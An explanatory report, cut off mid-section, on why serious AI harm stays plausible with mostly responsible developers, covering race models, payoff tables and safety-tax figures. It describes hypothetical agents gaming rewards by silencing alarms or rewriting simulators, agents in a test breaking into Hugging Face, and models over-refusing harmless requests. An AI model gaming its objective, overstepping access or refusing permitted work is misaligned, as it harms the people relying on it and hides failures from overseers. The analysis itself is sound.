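# Why AI safety may be hard to achieve even when most developers act responsibly

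## What the claim is and the terms it uses

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it focuses on *frontier developers*, the companies and state projects that build AI systems at or near the most capable yet made, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Companies like these employ safety researchers, test their systems before release and say publicly that they want to avoid disaster. Many people who study AI risk think that even if most of them mean it and back it with real work, that isn't enough to bring the danger largely under control.

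Their claim is this: even if most developers want to avoid serious harm and work to avoid it, a serious failure remains plausible.

The word "serious" needs a scale. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 kinds of risk. They called a harm catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. These thresholds seem mismatched, since one very bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, and the researchers warn that the thresholds may not be equivalent. Still, they show the size of event that people in this debate have in mind, which is much smaller than human extinction.

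### Two stronger claims that people confuse with this one

The argument doesn't assume that AI developers are reckless, though perhaps some are. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), defines an accident as harm that happens "despite developers having good intentions and following reasonable safety practices". It has a separate heading, "indifference", for firms that learn their product is dangerous and go on selling it, as tobacco companies did. The distinction affects what should be done, because if recklessness were the whole problem, stopping the reckless companies would be enough.

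Safety may be hard to achieve without disaster being certain. A survey by Saeri and colleagues gives a rough idea of current expert opinion. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems. The experts gave it, on average, a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm between late 2025 and late 2030 if organisations carry on as they are. In their estimates for a scenario where organisations adopt pragmatic safety measures, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, but only five stayed above 10%, and competitive dynamics was not one of those five.

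These numbers are averages of people's beliefs, and nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes, so they are good evidence of what informed people think but much weaker evidence of what will happen. Still, they fit "plausible, not certain", and the panel evidently thought that ordinary precautions would help. Estimates for extinction are lower still. Forecasters in an earlier tournament, which the survey cites, put the chance of AI causing it this century at about 3%.

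### What "responsible" means

"Responsible" can mean that a developer has good intentions, that it works carefully, or that its systems turn out to be safe. Working carefully includes testing, asking outsiders to check, and delaying a release when something looks wrong. People switch between these three meanings without noticing, which causes a lot of confusion.

A hypothetical company sells an AI agent that runs water treatment plants. The founders started it because they worry about unsafe AI. They postpone the launch by four months, pay outside engineers to look for faults, and fix every fault the engineers find. During training, the agent scores a point for each day without an alarm. In the company's simulator, the only way to avoid alarms is to keep the water clean, and the agent reliably does so. But real plants have a settings menu that the simulator lacked, and the agent uses it to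 raise the alarm thresholds. The alarms stay quiet, and contaminated water flows for nine days before a hospital notices.

In hindsight, good practice would of course have included the settings menu. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) discusses a similar imagined case, in which a coding agent maintains the software of a power grid. The agent earns reward for few outages and for code that passes simulation tests, so it rewrites the simulator. A developer can usually patch a reward against a particular failure once someone has spotted it, but there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. This is a thought experiment about a superintelligent agent, so it can't establish how often such things will happen, but it does explain why a missing test is easier to identify afterwards.

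Something comparable has happened on a tiny scale. Grey and Segerie recount that OpenAI researchers once reversed a plus and a minus sign in the reward they were using to train a language model. While the team slept, the model learned to write the most offensive text it could, in fluent English. Nobody had wanted that result, and it is debatable whether it counts as bad practice or bad luck. Real cases are often hard to classify in this way.

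*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines "responsible" strictly. It lists practices such as testing during development and being willing to abandon a project, but it counts a system as responsibly developed only if its risks are at a level most people would tolerate and the evidence for that is good enough. This standard is a sensible goal for a developer, but it makes the claim in this report hard to state, because developers whose systems by definition carry little risk will rarely cause disasters. This report therefore uses "responsible" in a more modest sense, to describe developers who want to avoid serious harm and spend real effort on it, but who may misjudge risks and still have to survive commercially.

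### Three routes to failure

Competition can make careful developers cut precautions, because each fears that a less careful rival will get ahead. The economic idea of an *externality*, a cost of someone's action that falls on others, helps explain why good intentions may not prevent this. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. A failure could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people who bought the cars. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing such harm because others bear much of the cost.

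The other idea is the *collective action problem*, a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, saw a collective action problem because they believed that many AI companies would like to take less risk than competition allows. If every company were happy with the risk it was taking, the companies would have nothing to cooperate about. They also admit that their analysis assumes some advantage in being first. Where latecomers do just as well, the pressure to hurry is much weaker.

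The second route is technical difficulty. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend, like the agent at the water plant. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the word more narrowly, only for cases where the system knows that its developer didn't intend what it is doing. It classes harm that the system causes without realising it as a "mistake". The broader meaning is more useful here because both kinds of behaviour are unwelcome surprises to a well-meaning developer.

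The third is *diffusion*, the spread of a capability from its first developers to many others. It happens when rivals catch up, when thieves copy a model's files, and when some developers release *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The more people have a capability, the more likely it is that one of them will engage in *misuse*, the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. Misuse doesn't require a malfunction, because the system may be doing exactly what its user asks.

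The routes also make one another worse:

- Competition leaves less time for finding technical faults, and it tempts companies to save money on security, which makes leaks and theft more likely.
- Technical difficulty makes competition harder to restrain, because a company that can't show how dangerous a system is will struggle to persuade its rivals, or its own investors, to wait.
- Diffusion brings in more competitors, and each one shortens the lead that a careful company could have spent on safety work.

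A developer who succeeds in reducing one danger can add to another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for making AI do what people want plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that faithfully serves its users will also serve the malicious ones. The paper argues that this conflict is avoidable in principle, because some methods could reduce misalignment without helping people who want to misuse the system.

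### Why "most" matters

Some harms grow roughly in proportion to the number of developers who get things wrong. If a tenth of the hiring software on the market discriminates unfairly, about a tenth of applicants suffer from it. When harms grow this way, a careful majority of developers prevents much of the harm.

Other harms need only one failure. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a hypothetical research team that wants to publish an AI system with biological research skills. The team reasonably thinks this could speed up medicine and save lives. Other groups with similar systems think publishing is too dangerous and keep theirs private. If the optimistic team publishes and someone uses the system to make a weapon, the other groups' caution won't have prevented it. The least worried group has in effect decided for everyone, and it can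 do so by misjudging the risk, without being malicious or lazy.

Some harms can also occur without any single developer failing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses the term "structural risks" for harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. The Google DeepMind strategy it describes concentrates on misuse and misalignment, partly because structural risks are so varied that each may need its own solution. That focus is reasonable for a technical research plan, but it means a company could carry out its plan well and still leave structural risks mostly to others.

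A careful majority still reduces the risk, because fewer careless developers means fewer chances for something to go wrong. One failure also doesn't automatically become a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a misaligned system may lack the access it would need to do much damage, and that people may contain a serious failure before it spreads. One failure is enough for some dangers, such as the publication of something nobody can take back, but not for many others.

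### How the argument developed

The 2019 paper by Askell and colleagues gives an early version of the argument about competition. It does not focus on catastrophe, and its examples include self-driving cars and facial recognition. Research on the most extreme risks mostly concerned a single advanced system that turns out to be misaligned. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of risks to whole societies, criticised that narrow focus. It sorts risks by whose actions cause them, whether those people act as a unit, and whether they act deliberately. It can therefore include a disaster that many people cause together but none of them wants.

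In the same year, Hendrycks and colleagues brought these arguments together in a survey for a wide audience. They describe four sources of catastrophic risk: malicious use, an AI race, accidents inside organisations, and "rogue" AI systems that escape human control. The survey already contains much of the claim. They write that even companies that want to take more care are likely to be "swept along by ...". They add that accidents happen even without competition or malice, citing industrial disasters as evidence.

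In places the survey goes further than the claim. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic genuinely care about safety, but write that these values "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures". That sounds like inevitability, and it rests mainly on an analogy with natural selection. It also fits badly with the rest of the survey, which calls the risks serious but not insurmountable and recommends regulation. How dangerous competition is depends on the rules, as a counterexample from Grey and Segerie shows. Drug companies compete fiercely, yet they rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs very expensive to sell.

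Sienicki and Sienicki's October 2026 analysis builds this kind of condition into its argument. It is a failure-mode analysis, a method for identifying what would have to go wrong at each step and which safeguards would have to fail. On their account, competition becomes a collective action problem only under some conditions, and liability, coordination or the commercial value of a reliable product can change the outcome. Sharing responsibility among many people can provide useful checks or leave gaps that nobody monitors. Each step toward disaster needs separate evidence.

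They also separate catastrophe from permanent loss, by which they mean extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, or a permanent end to people's influence over their own future. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and let *Q* be the chance that, if one happens, humanity still avoids all of those permanent outcomes. Let *r* be the chance of reaching one of them without any such catastrophe, for instance because people gradually hand over decisions until they can't take them back. Then:

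chance of permanent loss = *p* × (1 − *Q*) + *r*

The formula only organizes the quantities involved, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't assign numbers to them. A made-up example shows why it's useful. If *p* is 10% and *Q* is 95%, the first term is 0.5%. Someone with those beliefs could think a catastrophe quite plausible, even with mostly responsible developers, and still think extinction very unlikely unless *r* is large.

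## How a race can make careful developers cut precautions

A company has reason to slow down if it thinks it is about to build an extremely powerful AI system and that a rushed version could cause a disaster. But if a less careful company is close behind, slowing down may mean that the other company builds the system instead. *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) calls this dilemma the "deployment problem". The title compares AI development to a race in which anyone who moves too fast can set off a mine big enough to endanger all the other racers, including the careful ones.

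A developer's concern about safety can lead it to hurry. Karnofsky imagines two companies, A and B, that would both love to go slowly. Each worries that the other will develop advanced AI first and be less careful, so both of them race. People at A can reason this way without being greedy, as long as they believe the world is safer with A in the lead. People who start an AI company because they worry about AI probably do believe that about their own company.

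In a longer analysis from the same year, *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, Karnofsky used the term "inaction risk" for the danger that others will deploy powerful misaligned systems while a careful company waits. Because of this risk, a company might conclude that it should deploy a system with a real chance of causing a global catastrophe if the alternative is that someone else deploys a worse one. Karnofsky thought this should be a last resort, since whoever makes the decision will tend to be biased toward thinking the world is better off if they act first.

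The reasoning can go wrong, as a hypothetical example shows. Company A's managers think their own system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and company B's has a 20% chance. If launching first would stop B from launching, A's launch cuts the risk from 20% to 5%. If B launches anyway, and the two risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 24%, which is higher than if A had not launched. B's managers may also believe the reverse, that their own system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and A's has a 20% chance. The argument for hurrying works only if A has judged both companies correctly and launching first stops B from launching.

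Governments can reason this way too. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the example of the first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that it might ignite the atmosphere and urged the US government to delay for more calculations. The bomb team worked out that this was improbable, but Teller and others kept worrying until after the first test. The government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. People had hurried because of a wrong guess about a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) speculates that officials in a future AI race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

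### Why the companies may not just agree to be careful

Askell and colleagues explain why A and B may find it hard to agree to go slowly, even if both would rather do so. A company that spends less on safety to move faster can expect to rise in the ranking while the others fall, which gives the others a reason to cut their own safety spending. Once everyone has done so, the ranking is about the same as before, but all the systems are riskier.

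Their analysis uses a table of payoffs, which is easier to follow with numbers in it. These are invented, and higher is better:

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 1, B gets 10 |
| **A cuts corners** | A gets 10, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by cutting corners. The same is true for B, so both end up with 3 when they could have had 8. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Trust doesn't help, because even if A is certain that B will be careful, A still prefers 10 to 8.

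Now suppose that customers and courts punish careless companies, so that the 10s become 6s. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. Being careful is worth 8*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 7*p* to A, and cutting corners is worth 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 3*p*. Being careful is now the better choice if *p* is above one half, so trusting B can give A a reason to be careful.

Askell and colleagues expect companies to be more likely to cooperate under five conditions:

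- Each company is more confident that the others will be careful (a higher *p*).
- Companies gain more when everyone is careful (the 8s).
- A careful company loses less if its rivals turn out to be careless (the 1s).
- A careless company gains less from its rivals' care (the 10s).
- Everyone does worse when all of them cut corners (the 3s).

The last condition means that companies have more reason to cooperate if they are frightened enough of a disaster they would share. Trust and distrust can also reinforce themselves. For example, if company A visibly relies on company B, B has more reason to rely on A.

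Industries sometimes succeed in regulating their own safety. Askell and colleagues mention the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that inspects nuclear plants and helps their operators share good practice. People generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's equivalent, possibly because a government regulator backs it and can impose penalties.

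The payoff table is crude. Care comes in degrees, and Askell and colleagues point out that a company may neglect safety unintentionally because it failed to foresee the consequences. It may also be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement. This matters when most developers are responsible, since an honest mistake by one can look like cheating to the rest.

Some critics don't think the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing increases the risk of catastrophe, that people may overestimate what the winner gets, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, a well-informed company or country would often hold back out of pure self-interest. Much of this disagreement is about how bad losing to a rival would be compared with a disaster.

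### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that comparison. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

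The number µ determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 10, capabilities range from 0 to 10, and a team that drops all its precautions gains only 1 point. If µ is 0.5, a weak team can beat a strong and careful one by being reckless.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". The team doesn't care who succeeds if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

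This is a strange attitude for a responsible developer. People who care about the public should much prefer a rival's safe AI to a catastrophe, so their *e* should be well below 1. But a company considered purely as a business might have an *e* closer to 1, because bankruptcy could end it as surely as a disaster would, and it wouldn't pay for most of the damage a disaster did to others.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the situation in AI research at the time, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If every team has chosen the same *s*, one of them can consider lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε:

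- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. When this turns a defeat into a victory, the team gains *se* on average, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by *e*. The expected gain is ε*se*/µ.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*. In that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*.

At the equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives

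*s* = µ/(*en*)

as long as µ is less than *en*. If µ is equal to *en* or larger, cutting precautions doesn't pay and every team chooses *s* = 1. The probability of a disaster is 1 − *s*. With µ = 1, it comes out like this:

| Enmity | 2 teams | 5 teams | 20 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1 | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| *e* = 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The top left cell shows how competition can leave both teams worse off. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to about 0.54. But if the other team does the same, each again wins half the time, and both expected payoffs fall to 0.45. Each still has a reason to cut further, and they stop only at *s* = 0.5, where each still wins half the time but has an expected payoff of 0.25, half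 of what it started with.

The bottom row is the most relevant to a world of mostly responsible developers. Its teams like one another and barely mind losing. With two or five teams there is no risk, but with twenty the risk is 50%. In the derivation, cutting precautions adds the same amount to a team's chance of winning however many rivals it has. But with more rivals, the team is less likely to win anyway and have to live with its own carelessness. A team that expects to lose nineteen times out of twenty has little reason to worry about how safe its AI would be if it won. Friendly teams are therefore safe only while there are few of them, and with these numbers the limit is ten.

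In most newer models, more competitors means less safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though they expect building AGI to leave them worse off. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

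Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs, as long as the extra labs don't add to the danger at a given speed. If each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

### Whether knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous

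Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. If each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's, it chooses

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful, and weak ones gamble. When µ is less than *en* − *e* + 1, the probability of a disaster is 1 − µ*n*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)).

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the capability gap between the best team and the second best. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to more than Δ below the leader's. At the leader's chosen *s*, the extra danger of doing so just cancels out the benefit of winning. The smaller its lead, the less careful the leader can be, and with a rival right behind, it can hardly be careful at all. The probability of a disaster is 1 − µ/(*e*(*n*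 + 1)) when µ is less than *e*. When µ is larger, the formula has an additional term, (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ).

With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 1.5, the risk is 25% if neither team knows either team's capability, 50% if each knows only its own, and about 52% if both capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues presented it as a surprising result that the danger increases as the teams know more.

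"Racing to the Precipice" concludes that disaster becomes more likely as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, and that adding teams can also raise the risk. But its formulas produce cases where the reverse happens. When there are two teams, and both the enmity between them (*e*) and the importance of capability relative to risk-taking (µ) are 0.5, the risk is 50% if no team knows any capabilities, 78% if each knows only its own, and 67% if all are public. Making everything public is therefore safer than leaving each team to guess about its rival. If µ is 5 instead and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

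Emery-Xu and colleagues revised the finding about information more thoroughly. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed that the team with the highest score always wins, but research involves luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states and add a number *m*, which they call decisiveness, to represent how reliably the state in the lead wins. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 62% if *m* is 5 and 88% if *m* is 20. As *m* approaches infinity, their model becomes the older one.

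Risk mostly rises with *m*, because when *m* is low, luck will probably decide the race and states have little reason to give up safety for a small lead. When information is public, states may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are nearly level and drop their precautions. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information when *m* is above about 6 and less dangerous when it is below that.

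Part of the original finding survived: states are never worse off for not knowing their own capability. This isn't much use as a policy, since nobody can make a developer forget how good its systems are. Governments and companies have more influence over whether rivals can see each other's progress, and whether that visibility helps or hurts depends on *m*. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one. Frontier AI in 2026 seems to fit that description fairly well, which would be a reason to worry about rivals seeing each other's progress. But nobody has measured *m* for AI, and it isn't clear how anyone would.

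They illustrate both dangers with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and it rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had 4. Public knowledge of the Soviet arsenal might have prevented that rush. But the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 was fully public, and it made the United States speed up a satellite programme that President Eisenhower had been content to treat as a low priority. These examples were chosen to illustrate a theory, so they can't really test it. A missile build-up also differs from a drop in safety standards.

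Sharing research is different from revealing how good one's systems are. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. The labs would then slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan accepts that real openness falls short of this, because publication takes time and labs keep some of their work private. Foreign rivals and people who want to misuse the research can also read what the labs publish.

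### How much depends on the model's assumptions

The percentages in these models are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues deliberately left out a lot. Some of the omissions make the race look worse than it is, and others make it look better.

They assume a single finish line with one winner. Askell and colleagues doubt that AI development has to work like that. It may be an endless race in which developers can survive losing a round. In the model, survivable losses and any advantage for latecomers both correspond to a low *e*, which reduces the risk. But assuming a single winner also means that only the winner can cause a disaster, which is too optimistic, because a developer in second place may also test or release a dangerous system. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended their model to let the loser's safety count too, and found that both sides then take less care, because each gets less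 of the benefit of its own precautions. In the two-team example with µ = 1.5 and no information, giving the loser's safety the same weight as the winner's raises the risk from 25% to 62.5%.

The teams in the 2013 model also choose their safety level once and never reconsider. Real companies watch one another, and sometimes that makes them slower. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may launch too early when being first is an advantage, but may also wait to learn from a rival's experiments. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time, and mutual restraint becomes possible when the danger is high enough. A company's leaders might also spend far more on safety than they had planned if a test frightened them.

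In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put 338 people into two-player races in which they could react to each other. In each round, a player could move 1 step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely, and the unsafe move also paid more immediately. Unsafe moves increased the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either.

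The researchers also found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so, and that players who were behind tended to take more risks than players who were ahead. These patterns fit the idea that rivals lead each other to take more risks, but the researchers found them by searching the data after their main predictions had failed, so the results need to be replicated. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would act if one player's gamble could ruin both.

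The assumption that teams know their own risk is perhaps the least realistic. A team that chooses *s* = 0.9 knows that it is accepting a 10% chance of disaster. No frontier developer knows its risk that precisely, and a race will tend to favour those that underestimate it. If two equally capable companies are both willing to accept a 10% risk, and one wrongly believes that a certain shortcut is harmless, that company will take the shortcut and probably win, even if it cares as much about safety as the other.

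Finally, the model has no customers, courts or regulators, which keep drug companies from racing to the bottom on safety. If a regulator in the model banned any safety level below 0.9, the risk would be at most 10%, regardless of how many teams there were or how much they disliked each other. The threat of lawsuits would do less, since a big enough disaster would cost far more than a company could pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is limited evidence on how well these work in the long term. An enforced minimum looks much stronger in theory, but the regulator would need a way to determine a developer's *s*, which even the developers can't currently do.

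## What safety costs a developer and what carelessness costs it

In the race models, a team that takes precautions falls behind. If precautions took no time or money, nobody would gain by skipping them, and the argument that competition makes careful developers careless would mostly fail. It would also be weaker if companies lost a lot through carelessness. By late 2026, some real figures existed for what companies spend on precautions and what they lose through carelessness.

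The *safety tax* is researchers' term for the speed, money or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, take the term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who used it to mean the extra cost of deploying a system that shares human values instead of an equivalent one that doesn't.

### What developers pay

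Computing power is the easiest part of the tax to measure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month, OpenAI extended its automatic monitoring to much more of its internal work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of the monitored inference compute, which is the compute used to run trained models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company didn't disclose how much of its total compute it monitors, so the share of total compute spent on monitoring is unknown.

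Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to detect and block dangerous answers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bioweapons classifiers account for close to 5% of total inference costs for some models, which cuts into the company's profit margins. Research can bring such costs down quickly. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an early version added 23.7% to compute costs, while its successor adds only about 1%.

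Delay and staff time are harder to price. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It wrote that the new security measures had required "substantial engineering work" and had caused "great cost and delays", but did not give a figure.

A model can also refuse work that would have been safe. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which Claude models screened biological sequences, some of them toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences and 83% of the toxins, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% of the harmless sequences and 76% of the toxins. Sonnet therefore refused almost six times as many harmless sequences as Opus, but only slightly more toxins. A third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, refused almost nothing, but it also let every toxin through.

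Finally, safety training can make a model worse at other things. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to avoid this, defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score doesn't drop. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats some loss as inevitable. It cites an experiment that trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples. The set that made the model safer also reduced its general abilities more, though two sets are too few to establish a rule. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews several kinds of evidence and concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. Sometimes a developer wants the loss, as when the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from a model's training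 data.

Safety training can make a model's answers less helpful even when it doesn't refuse. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open-weight models with copies whose refusal mechanism they had disabled. They used 1,800 prompts in six languages, all harmless but likely to look suspicious, and had another AI model judge which answer was more helpful. On two of their three sets of prompts, refusals explained little of the difference. The safety-trained models often answered, but with less complete or less practical advice. The loss of helpfulness was greater in most of the other languages than in English, and many of them also got weaker protection against harmful requests.

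These results suggest that the tax depends heavily on how well a developer does the work, and that much of it is avoidable. But the published figures probably understate the tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which describes a method with only a marginal effect on general capabilities, points out that developers are more likely to adopt techniques with a low tax. The techniques in use will therefore tend to be low-tax ones. Nobody yet knows how to make a far more capable system reliably safe, so the tax for doing that is unknown.

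### How developers can spend cheaper safety on speed

The interactive model in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) shows how lowering the safety tax can fail to make AI safer.

Suppose a company can set its AI agent's performance at any level, and each point of performance adds 0.1% to the risk of a disaster. The company chooses 20 points and accepts a 2% risk. Then researchers publish a breakthrough that halves the risk at every level, and the company has new options:

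- It can stay at 20 points and cut the risk to 1%.
- It can move to 40 points and keep the risk at 2%.
- It can settle somewhere in between, such as 30 points and 1.5%.

With no rivals, the company might well choose something in between. But its rivals have read the same research, and if one moves to 40 points, the company will lose customers by staying at 20. If every company moves to 40, each has the same 2% risk as before and none has gained on the others.

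The outcome changes if developers reach a limit on performance. Suppose nobody knows how to build anything above 25 points. The company moves to 25, and its risk falls to 1.25%. A reckless company would already have been at 25 points, with a risk of 2.5%, so the breakthrough halves its risk. Modeling Cooperation, the group that helped build the app, draws the odd conclusion that safety improvements may be most useful when companies don't care about safety. Companies that do care have been holding back, so a safety improvement gives them room to speed up.

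This behaviour is called *risk compensation*, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risk smaller. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Competition usually makes the effect stronger, but *Notes on risk compensation* shows that it can occur even when an AI lab has no rivals.

In this second model, outsiders do an amount *S* of safety work, and the lab then chooses how much capability *C* to deploy. The chance of survival is e^(−*C*/*S*). If everyone survives, the outcome is worth *C* + *k* to the lab, where *k* is how much better it considers a world without AI than a catastrophe. A small increase in *C* raises the value of surviving by a proportion 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of surviving by a proportion 1/*S*. The lab stops where the two are equal, so it chooses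 *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if *S* is less than *k*. With *k* = 1, it comes out like this:

| Safety work | Capability, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 100 | 99 | 37% | 3 | 97% |

The percentages are not realistic, but aviation shows a similar pattern. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for people to fly in, further improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly. Racing drivers have more to gain from taking risks, since going slightly faster can win the race. Studies of NASCAR drivers have found especially strong risk compensation, which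 means that drivers take more risks when their cars become safer.

AI developers are probably like racing drivers, because they can nearly always gain something by making a system more capable or giving it more freedom. *Notes on risk compensation* takes no position on how large the effect is in AI, but it suggests one possible case. Training models on human ratings of their answers makes them more reliable, which may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models.

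Users may also compensate for safer models by taking fewer precautions. *The AI Safety Paradox*, an essay from the Collective Intelligence Project, argues that when a company shows its chatbot refusing to write malicious code, software developers take this as permission to skip their own security controls. It compares the chatbot to a bank teller who follows every rule but can't see that a transaction is part of a larger fraud. Banks have transaction limits and alarms because they expect tellers to make mistakes. The danger is plausible, but the essay gives no data on how often software developers skip such protections.

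### When making computing power dearer helps

Developers may use safety improvements to move faster, so a government might try to make speed more expensive, for instance by taxing AI chips. Jensen and colleagues found that this could help or hurt safety.

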